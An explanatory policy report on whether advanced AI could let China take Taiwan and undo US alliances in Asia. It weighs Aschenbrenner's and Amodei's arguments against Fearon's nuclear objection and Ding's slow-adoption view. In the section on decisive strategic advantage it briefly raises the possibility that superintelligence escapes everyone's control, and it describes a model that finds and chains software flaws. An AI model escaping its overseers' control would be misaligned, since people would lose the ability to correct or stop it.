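# Advanced AI and Chinese state power: the risks to Taiwan and to US alliances

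## Background on Taiwan, the Chinese military and US commitments

Some American officials, researchers and AI executives argue that advanced AI could make the Chinese state much more powerful abroad. Advanced AI means systems at or beyond today's frontier, including the far more capable ones that some people expect. The two most discussed risks are that China might blockade or conquer Taiwan, the island democracy it claims as its territory, and that the alliances through which the United States has protected Japan, South Korea and others since the 1950s might weaken or end. Critics reject some or all of this argument. Both sides assume some knowledge of Taiwan's unusual legal position, what the United States has and has not promised, and where the world's best chips are made.

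### Taiwan's status

Taiwan has its own elected government, armed forces and passports, but few states recognise it as a country. Its formal name is the Republic of China. China's Qing Empire ceded the island to Japan in 1895. The Republic of China, then the government of the mainland, took it over in 1945, lost the Chinese civil war to the Communist Party in 1949 and retreated there. The Communists founded the People's Republic of China, which claims Taiwan but has never controlled it. Taiwan remained under martial law until 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. Since 2000 the presidency has passed peacefully between the two leading parties three times, according to the Congressional Research Service's background briefing *Taiwan* (2026).

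About 23 million people live under this government. President Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party, in office since May 2024, holds that Taiwan is already a sovereign country. His opponents in the Kuomintang, who control the legislature together with a smaller party, want to lower tensions through engagement with Beijing and remain open to unifying one day with a democratic China. Most voters want neither unification nor a declaration of independence. *Averting War* (Anders, Chen-Wernick and colleagues, 2026), a student task-force report from the University of Washington, cites long-running polls by Taiwan's National Chengchi University that show a lasting preference for the status quo. Most respondents in those polls call themselves Taiwanese, rather than Chinese or both.

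Beijing regards the dispute over Taiwan as unfinished business from China's civil war. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has said that he will "strive for peaceful reunification" but "will never promise to renounce the use of force". He ties unification to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", which the party aims to complete by 2049. In March 2026, after US intelligence agencies published their assessment of China's plans for Taiwan, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that Taiwan "is China's internal affair", as AFP reported in *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026).

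### What the United States has promised Taiwan

Until the end of 1978, the United States recognised the government in Taipei as the government of China and had a defence treaty with it. It switched recognition to Beijing on 1 January 1979 and ended the treaty a year later. In the joint communiqué announcing the switch, the United States said that it "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China, without saying that it agreed.

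Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which still governs US relations with Taiwan. Under title 22, section 3302 of the U.S. Code (2024), the United States "will make available" the arms that Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The president must promptly tell Congress of any threat to the island, and the two must then determine "appropriate action" through constitutional processes. The law does not define that action, which could range from a note of protest to the deployment of a carrier group.

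The rest of the act is a statement of policy. In section 3301 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, Congress declared that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, would be of "grave concern". It also declared that the United States would maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. In 2021 Congress added that this capacity should extend to resisting a "fait accompli", meaning a Chinese seizure of Taiwan before US forces could respond effectively. Congress did not commit the United States to using this capacity.

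Under its policy of strategic ambiguity, the United States does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan. Chinese leaders therefore have to plan for a possible war with the United States. Taiwan's leaders have reason to spend on their own defence and not to declare independence, because they cannot count on US help. Critics want "strategic clarity", an open commitment to defend the island, because they doubt that ambiguity still deters a China this strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) briefing on defence issues sets out both cases. President Donald Trump has added to the uncertainty. In May 2026 he said that he was holding a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "in abeyance" and called it a "very good negotiating chip". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress the next month that the policy had not changed.

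Strategic ambiguity and strategic clarity both rest on the assumption that US forces could defeat an attack on Taiwan if a president chose to send them, and this assumption bears directly on AI. If it stopped being true, and Beijing knew it, what Washington said about defending Taiwan would matter much less.

### How the treaty allies differ

The United States does have defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia, and through NATO with Canada and most of Europe.

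| Partner | Basis | US commitment if attacked | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Taiwan Relations Act, 1979 | President and Congress determine "appropriate action" | Taiwan |
| Japan | Treaty of 1960, replacing one of 1951 | Act to meet the common danger | Territory under Japanese administration |
| South Korea | Treaty of 1953 | Act to meet the common danger | Pacific territory under either party's administration |
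| Philippines | Treaty of 1951 | Act to meet the common danger | Home territory; Pacific islands, forces, ships and aircraft |
| Australia | ANZUS Treaty, 1951 | Act to meet the common danger | The Pacific area |
| NATO members | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | Treat the attack as one on all, and take the action each member thinks necessary | Europe, Turkey, North America and the North Atlantic |

The Pacific treaties do not oblige the United States to go to war, as the legal scholar Erika de Wet shows in the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity*. The parties to the ANZUS Treaty undertake to "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with their constitutional processes, and the other Pacific treaties have very similar wording. De Wet argues that this creates little more than a legal duty to consult and to consider a response. NATO's Article 5 is more strongly worded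 but also lets each member choose its action.

Japan's guarantee is closer to Taiwan's on paper than most people think, but the two differ more in practice. US presidents have said openly that they would defend treaty allies, and large US forces are based in Japan and South Korea. For several allies, the promise includes extended deterrence, a commitment meant to deter attacks by promising to defend them, with nuclear weapons if needed. The United States could abandon Taiwan without breaking a treaty, but that might not reassure its allies much. De Wet finds a "fear of abandonment" in virtually all US allies in the region, and recent quarrels with Washington have added to it.

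US allies could also be drawn into a Taiwan war that began without them. The treaties place obligations on the allies as well as on the United States, and an article in The National Interest (2024) points out that those with the Philippines, Australia and South Korea cover Guam and Hawaii, where US forces in such a war would have bases. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, described a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as a potential "survival threatening situation", which can justify military action under Japanese law.

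### The Chinese military and the 2027 goal

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's main military force and answers to the Communist Party rather than to the state. It last fought a war in 1979. Xi has rebuilt its command structure since 2012, with five joint theatre commands to make the services fight together. In *China's military preparations*, the Australian think tank ASPI counts roughly 20,000 troops in the brigades that train specially for landings around Taiwan.

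An invasion would be the PLA's hardest option. Its troops would have to cross a strait about 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, hold a beachhead and then fight through dense cities and mountains. Beijing could instead bombard the island or blockade it, using military force to cut off traffic. It could also impose a quarantine, a milder measure in which coast guard and customs officers restrict traffic in the name of law enforcement. A blockade or quarantine would hurt Taiwan because it imports almost 98% of its energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026).

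The year 2027 comes up often in this debate and is often misunderstood. Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned in 2021 of a threat to Taiwan within six years, and Fox News reports that people in Washington came to speak of a "Davidson window". In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had instructed the PLA "to be ready by 2027 to conduct a successful invasion". Burns added that this was a goal for military capability and not necessarily a sign that Xi meant to invade. GDN Online notes that 2027 is also the centenary of the PLA's founding.

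The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, lists three goals for the PLA for 2027. It is to be capable of "strategic decisive victory" against Taiwan, "strategic counterbalance" against the United States in nuclear weapons and other strategic fields, and "strategic deterrence and control" towards the rest of the region. The Pentagon concludes that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. However, according to Focus Taiwan's (2025) summary of the report, China's leaders see the PLA improving but are still unsure that it could seize the island while holding off the United States.

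The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI (2026), assesses that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. It describes the PLA's progress as "steady but uneven" and says Chinese officials recognise that a landing would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), observes that this contradicts a widespread interpretation of what Burns had said. It does not contradict Burns himself or the Pentagon, since Xi could order the PLA to be ready to invade without ordering an invasion. The Washington Times (2026) disputed the assessment, writing that it "minimized the threat from China". The public knows of Xi's instruction only through US officials, who have not published the intelligence behind it.

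ODNI also says that before using force, Beijing would weigh the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics, and whether the United States would intervene. AI could plausibly change the PLA's readiness, and therefore the losses the United States would risk by intervening.

### Compute and Taiwan's chips

Developers train a modern AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its data well. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which tens of thousands of specialised chips do in parallel. Over the past decade, models have generally become more capable as developers used more computing power, or compute, to train them. Running a finished model also takes compute, so a country with more chips can run more copies and let each work longer on a problem. This is why the United States and some allies have imposed export controls, which limit the sale of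 advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

Factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most of those factories belong to one firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC started in 1987, with government backing, as a manufacturer of chips that other companies design. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has no factories of its own. Orders from many such customers let TSMC pay for plants that cost tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers learned from each generation of chips how to reduce defects in the next. Most competitors dropped out as costs rose. Suppliers and skilled workers gathered around the plants, so the industry would be slow to reproduce elsewhere, though TSMC has been investing in three factories in Arizona since 2020. Some analysts think this concentration protects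 Taiwan, while others think it gives China more reason to seize the island.

### The argument and its critics

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. This standard is very demanding. The United States did not meet it even when it alone had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, since it did not dictate terms to the Soviet Union or keep its monopoly.

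With these definitions in hand, the argument about China has four steps:

1. Advanced AI greatly increases the power of the Chinese state.
2. That power makes Taiwan takeable, by invasion, blockade or intimidation.
3. The loss of Taiwan, or an American withdrawal from the region, breaks the US alliances.
4. China then dominates Asia, and perhaps the world.

Each step could fail even if the earlier ones held. Someone who thought each step 75% likely, given the earlier steps, should put the whole chain at about 32%. But the same conclusion could be reached in other ways. The United States might withdraw for reasons unrelated to AI, and a China with a decisive strategic advantage would hardly need to take Taiwan first. Being able to take Taiwan also doesn't mean that China would do it, just as the 2027 goal is a target for military capability and not a date for war.

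Five positions on this argument recur:

- Those most worried about Chinese power hold that whoever leads in advanced AI could dominate the rest, and that China must not be the one.
- Sceptics of rapid change hold that AI will shift power slowly, because armies and economies take decades to absorb a new technology.
- Critics of the race hold that the contest to build superintelligence first is more dangerous than a Chinese lead.
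- The Chinese government holds that it seeks development and not hegemony, and that Taiwan is no business of foreigners.
- Advocates of retrenchment, a deliberate reduction of military commitments abroad, hold that the United States could stop defending Taiwan, and perhaps some of its allies, and still be safe.

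## The view that advanced AI could let China dominate

Those who hold this view expect AI to determine which countries are powerful, and they see China as the only serious rival to the United States in building it. They disagree about how good China's AI would have to be for China to dominate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the stronger claim in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), arguing that whoever leads on superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the weaker claim that China could pull ahead even if its AI were only as good as America's. People often conflate the two claims, but they rest on different premises, so an argument that refutes one can fail to refute the other.

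### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

The strong claim begins with AI's effect on research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates that the cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Several trends multiply to produce that growth. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power in their largest training runs, better algorithms make that computing about three times as effective, and improvements after training add roughly another factor of three. While AI does little research, its growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI systems do as much research as people, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate, and each better model helps to build the next. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could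 then take less than ten years.

Faster progress can make a lead matter more without making it longer. If technology advances ten times as fast as before, a country that stays six months behind is missing what would once have been five years of progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this argument the "dominance doctrine" and describes a stronger version, in which the gap keeps widening because the leader's better systems also do better research. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei is more cautious and sees "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead becomes a durable one.

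Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military consequences. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and stealth. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth about as much. The comparison leaves out that the coalition had spent those decades building the weapons and training people to use them, which a country two years ahead in AI would have to do in two years.

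Of the possible routes to dominance, hacking would require the least building. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a lead of months might let a country shut down a rival's armed forces before deploying any new weapons of its own. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites the company's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a sign of what is coming. The model can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. But the Firefox result shows that the model also helps defenders, and a browser is a much easier target than a military network cut off from the internet.

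A rival with nuclear weapons might still retaliate after losing its networks, so the strong claim holds only if AI can also neutralize those weapons. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons at their bases, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Those factories would matter even without a nuclear confrontation. If robots could do physical work, including building more robots, output would no longer depend on the number of workers. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. After ten years, an economy growing at 30% a year would be almost 14 times its original size, while one growing at 3% would be 1.3 times. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million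 working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture, and so on. He writes that a nation whose AI was three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

For all this to add up to a decisive strategic advantage, five things have to be true:

1. AI systems take over most AI research, and progress speeds up greatly as a result.
2. Rivals cannot catch up, by their own work or by theft, before the leader has used its lead.
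3. The leader turns new designs into working weapons, in large numbers, within that time.
4. Those weapons make nuclear retaliation too weak to deter.
5. The leader keeps control of its own AI.

Aschenbrenner doubts that the second premise holds for America, because he thinks security at American labs is so poor that China could steal their algorithms or the finished models. Amadori and colleagues point out that the fifth premise separates his position from the belief that superintelligence would escape everyone's control. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, questions the steps between these two premises. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why energy, logistics, alliances and manufacturing should count for so little in comparison.

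### Why parity might be enough

Amodei's weaker claim depends much more on manufacturing. He made it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the American frontier. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. (By June 2026 he wrote that it would probably arrive if existing trends continued for another year or two.) He thought the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a while, if China could not get the chips. If it could, both sides would have such AI, but he doubted that the balance would last. China could probably direct more "talent, capital, and focus" to military uses, which, combined with its large industrial base, might give it a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

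The argument is that AI multiplies the capacity a country already has. If two countries' capacity grows by the same proportion, the one with more factories and more freedom to direct them to military production gains more. An Anthropic paper goes further in one of its two scenarios for 2028. China's models are still a few months behind, but its government and companies adopt them faster, and the balance of power shifts in China's favour. The paper also argues that a regime could field a new capability in targeting or drone coordination within weeks of a model acquiring it, which is faster than all but a few armed forces have ever fielded anything.

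This claim requires China to obtain enough chips and to turn AI into military strength faster than the United States and its allies combined. It doesn't require a permanent lead or a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. Amodei offers little support for the second condition beyond his remark about talent and capital. Anthropic's own paper describes American labs as having a "colossal capital advantage", which is consistent with his remark only if Beijing's power to direct money to the military matters more than the amount. If China's advantage is industrial, the United States could respond by building more missiles, drones and ships as well as by improving its AI.

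The weaker claim is more relevant to Taiwan, because China would not have to dominate the world or disarm the United States to win a war close to its own coast.

### Power that needs nobody's consent

Much of this would apply to any country that got ahead, but opponents of a Chinese lead argue that it would be especially bad because of the kind of state China is. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out repression, and soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and officers can mount a coup. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this dependence on human enforcers. Aschenbrenner describes how that could lead to millions of robot police, AI systems that check every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection, and armed forces "programmed to be perfectly obedient" to one leader.

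How much surveillance helps governments survive is an empirical question, but if this picture is right, it has consequences abroad as well as at home. A leader who does not need willing soldiers has one less reason to avoid a costly war. Dictatorship would also be harder to end. Past dictatorships eventually fell, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove nearly every threat to a dictator's rule. He says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes this line and his judgement that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

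*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic and does not make a country a threat to others. The essay adds that, by Amodei's own account, the Chinese are the people most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression in China. The usual reply points to China's conduct. Aschenbrenner cites its aims for Taiwan, and Amodei says its government has "behaved aggressively on the world stage" and would be less restrained with better AI. But this reply relies on a judgement about the Communist Party's intentions, which Aschenbrenner concedes he does not know.

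People who hold this view think other governments could also misuse such power. Amodei wants the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic law enforcement, because a drone army might carry out an unlawful order that American soldiers would refuse.

### The nuclear objection

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence. To escape retaliation, a state with superintelligence would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or intercept practically every weapon the rival launched. A rival that feared either could take countermeasures, even without advanced AI of its own.

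Many of these countermeasures are simple. The rival could deploy decoys, make some choices by coin toss so that no computer could predict them, and cut its launch systems off from outside networks. It could move missile submarines into large inland lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it would turn to other ways of delivering bombs, such as smuggling them into the attacker's cities or hiding them on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon thinks hacking would help the attacker less than it seems, because a disabled command system can soon be working again unless a physical attack follows.

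The attack would also be extremely complicated and impossible to rehearse. If the attacker had to destroy 100 hidden weapons and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all 100 only about 37% of the time. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could work out the real odds, since they depend on thousands of uncertain steps with no test data. He points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside America's but whose small nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, enormous AI-driven growth would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

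Aschenbrenner allowed that science may have unknown limits, but his argument also relied on weapons that nobody can yet describe, including a way to deactivate warheads remotely. Fearon compares this reasoning to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players invent the rules as they go. If AI can do anything imaginable, no defence is possible and no policy makes sense.

The better reply is that hiding weapons and redesigning command systems could take years, and a state months away from overwhelming superiority might act before its rival had finished. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a while and that rushing to restore them would also be dangerous, but he thinks the leading state would be unlikely to gamble on a first strike in the meantime. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define the condition for a decisive strategic advantage more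 precisely. The attacker has to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it finds acceptable, which need not be zero. They consider it "not at all clear" that AI could achieve this.

Fearon's argument is stronger than Aschenbrenner's when applied to a well-prepared nuclear power such as the United States. Aschenbrenner lists capabilities that might defeat today's arsenals but does not show that they would still work against the countermeasures. The fourth premise of the strong claim therefore looks doubtful, however fast AI progresses.

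Fearon largely accepts the weaker claim, that AI could help a state take territory from an opponent without nuclear weapons. He names Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run more risk can win even if its army is weaker. A war over Taiwan would test whether Washington or Beijing cared more. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance and better sensors make them easier to hit. He makes an exception for cases where only one side can disable the enemy's communications while protecting its own, which could greatly help an attacker in the short run.

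### What the holders recommend

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the most ambitious proposal. In its 2024 annual report, it urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. It also recommended multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority access to supplies under defence rules.

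Aschenbrenner worries most about theft and electricity. In 2024 he thought China could make good enough chips and could build power stations much faster than the United States, so his most urgent demand was to "lock down the AI labs" against spies. He also wanted the largest data centres to be in the United States and the labs to work more closely with the intelligence agencies and the military. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on how governments would behave.

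Amodei and his company, Anthropic, consider chips decisive. In 2025 Amodei called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could stop China from getting millions of them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a year later he said China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that he saw no reason to help it through the "critical period". Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, tighten controls on chipmaking tools and end Chinese firms' use of restricted American chips in foreign data centres. It also wants penalties for unauthorised "distillation", in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. The company's goal is an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. If Aschenbrenner was right about Chinese chips, the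 measures would delay China less than the company expects.

Amodei later proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and AI-enabled defences with each other and deny the technology to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

In September 2026 Amodei seemed to change course. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because work on preventing the risks could no longer keep up. He proposed three stages, which Alberto summarises in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, then labs in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually other countries, including China, would join.

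Amodei still warns in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the United States and ..." (quoted in KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asks Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

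The two positions are compatible if a country can use its lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024 that the United States might "cash in" part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country only two months ahead would end up four months behind. On this reasoning, export controls could let the United States slow down without losing its lead. But Amodei's parity argument limits how long the slowdown could last, because it implies that letting China catch up would be unsafe.

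A longer slowdown would need China's agreement, and Amodei accepts that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". This is the hardest part of his plan to carry out, because China would have to accept limits on its AI while the United States works to keep China behind. KPBS reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump objected that slowing down could let China surpass the United States.

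Aschenbrenner expected China to negotiate only once it had clearly lost. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on the technology's spread. China would have to trust that promise when it could no longer enforce it. Patell and Guest explain that this is difficult because the gains from breaking such a promise could far exceed any penalty, and a later American government might have different aims. Chinese leaders who expected to end up in this position would have a reason to sabotage or attack the American programme before it succeeded.

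## The view that AI will shift power slowly

Sceptics of rapid change accept that AI will matter a great deal, perhaps as much as electricity, but they think armies and economies will need decades to use it well. If they are right, a lead of a year or two in models would probably disappear long before anyone could turn it into dominance.

### Why adoption matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for a slow shift in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and prompt further inventions in many industries. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse", and that nearly every sector of the economy could use a general-purpose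 technology. Ding expects the largest gains from such a technology to come decades after its invention and to go to whichever country adopts it most widely. Other scholars had focused on which country invented the most important new products and dominated the industries making them.

Ding's main example is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914, when it overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Germany looked at least as promising if judged by invention, since it had excellent chemists and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But American manufacturers were better at spreading machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that workers could swap parts between products. Arms makers had developed these methods earlier in the century, and makers of sewing machines, farm equipment and bicycles gradually adopted them. Ding largely credits schools and technical standards that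 produced many competent mechanical engineers.

The example shows why a country can lead in research and still fall behind. It is less informative about war, because one country can have the leading economy while another has the stronger military for a long time. In 1914 Britain still had the strongest navy in the world, although the American economy was much larger. China could likewise gain an advantage in the Taiwan Strait without first overtaking the United States overall.

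### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

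Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters try the products, for instance by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations change how they work. Progress at the first stage, which AI companies measure with benchmarks, need not produce equal progress at the others. One reason is what Narayanan calls the capability-reliability gap. A system that can do a task may still fail too often for anyone to depend on it.

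Electricity shows why the last stage takes so long. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but productivity in American factories made its large gains only in the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one engine driving all its machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced that engine with an electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, but they often waited to do this until they needed a new building anyway.

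In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that he expects AI's effects to unfold "over a period of decades, not months or years".

### From a capable model to military power

Ding finds the same pattern in armed forces. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an essay in his newsletter, ChinAI, he writes that electricity changed militaries over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through dramatic new weapons.

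Slow procurement and a lack of data could delay the military use of AI. Suppose a lab builds a model that finds warships in satellite images better than any human analyst. A navy first has to buy it. Defence ministries usually plan their budgets well in advance, and many of their contracts fix in detail what the supplier must deliver, which suits ships better than software that changes every few months. The navy also needs the right data. Images of merchant ships are plentiful, but it may have few of an enemy's decoys and camouflage, and the enemy can change both when a war begins.

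Testers then need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that the model makes a mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000. They may have to repeat these trials when the developer updates the model. They can run many of them in simulation, but a simulation includes only the tricks its designers have thought of. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, raises a similar difficulty about a nuclear first strike, which no attacker could rehearse.

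Even a well-tested model cannot destroy a target by itself. Its findings have to reach a missile crew over networks that the enemy is trying to jam, and the crew needs missiles. Factories have to make those missiles, along with the motors, batteries and explosives for any drones. Staff officers have to learn new routines. Commanders have to learn when to believe the model, since they gain nothing if they always ignore it and may mistakenly fire at a ferry if they trust it too much. Officers and commanders learn these things mostly through exercises, and the PLA has no recent war to learn from.

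These steps limit how much a better model can help. If a new weapon takes ten years to reach the forces and engineers spend two of those years designing it, a model that made design instantaneous would still leave eight years.

Anthropic claims that a regime could field new AI capabilities within weeks, citing the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to about that length. Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in the war's drones. The comparison is also weak because Ukraine's engineers get results from the front every day and can tolerate cheap drones that often fail. A force preparing its first landing across a strait has neither advantage. Anthropic's claim is more plausible for hacking, which a small team can do without factories, though someone still has to find a way into the target network and keep it open until the attack.

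### What slow adoption means for the United States and China

If Ding is right about adoption, an American lead in models matters less than Aschenbrenner thinks. It may also be hard to turn into lasting profit or influence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are becoming commodities. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month. Ding adds that the American company Perplexity lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

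If AI shifts power slowly, China's factories would matter more. An essay from Harvard Kennedy School argues that leadership in language models does not automatically carry over to machines in the physical world. It attributes China's strength there to a combination of local governments that follow central guidance, state investors, a large home market, and manufacturers willing to use humanoid robots and industrial AI in their factories. In recent years, China has installed about half of the world's new industrial robots. American Affairs points out that the United States has many regulatory barriers to building physical infrastructure. Factories that can quickly adopt AI to make cars and electronics might also do so to make drones and missiles.

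Ding does not think China has the advantage in adoption. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he finds China much worse at spreading technology than people assume. He notes in ChinAI that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the rate of American businesses, even though China has strong cloud companies such as Alibaba. He also says that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between civilian and military industry, despite its official policy of "military-civil fusion".

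Both could be right, because they address different questions. Cloud use is a reasonable guide to how readily ordinary firms will adopt AI software, and so to long-run economic growth, but a poor guide to how many drones a country can build. Production matters more in a war over Taiwan, so Ding's figures do not refute Amodei's parity argument. The diffusion argument even lends it some support, since it implies that the side with the better model will not necessarily win. Ding's case then rests on his evidence that the Chinese military makes poor use of civilian industry.

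How quickly AI is expected to shift power also affects the case for export controls. Ding argues that controls could push China to develop its own advanced chips and move supply chains out of Washington's reach. If AI will decide the balance of power by 2028, these effects may come too late to matter. If the shift takes ten years or more, China may have its own supply of advanced chips by the time they matter most, and the United States will have lost its leverage.

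Slow adoption need not favour the country that adopts most eagerly, either. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) takes up Ding's description of AI competition as a sprint to build the technology followed by a marathon to use it, and adds that accidents will slow countries down. He cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, systems that can take actions on their own, but only one in five said it had a mature way of governing them. Jackson thinks a country that loses the sprint could still come out ahead if it handles accidents better.

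### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The strongest reply to this view is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could help people adopt it. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but AI that does research and engineering could write the software connecting a new model to old systems, simulate thousands of tests, plan new production lines and train the staff. It could also speed up the development of its successors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that automation will expand the effective workforce of each leading American lab from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. If so, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI, because the slowest part of adopting electricity was human work that AI could now do.

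The reply is persuasive for office work and software, but less so for sea trials, explosives plants and a general's willingness to risk a fleet on a model's judgement. Robots might eventually remove some of the physical delays, but they would have to be built first. Other delays are a matter of choice. A government that badly wanted a new weapon could skip tests and accept more failures, and Beijing might do so before a war it had decided to fight.

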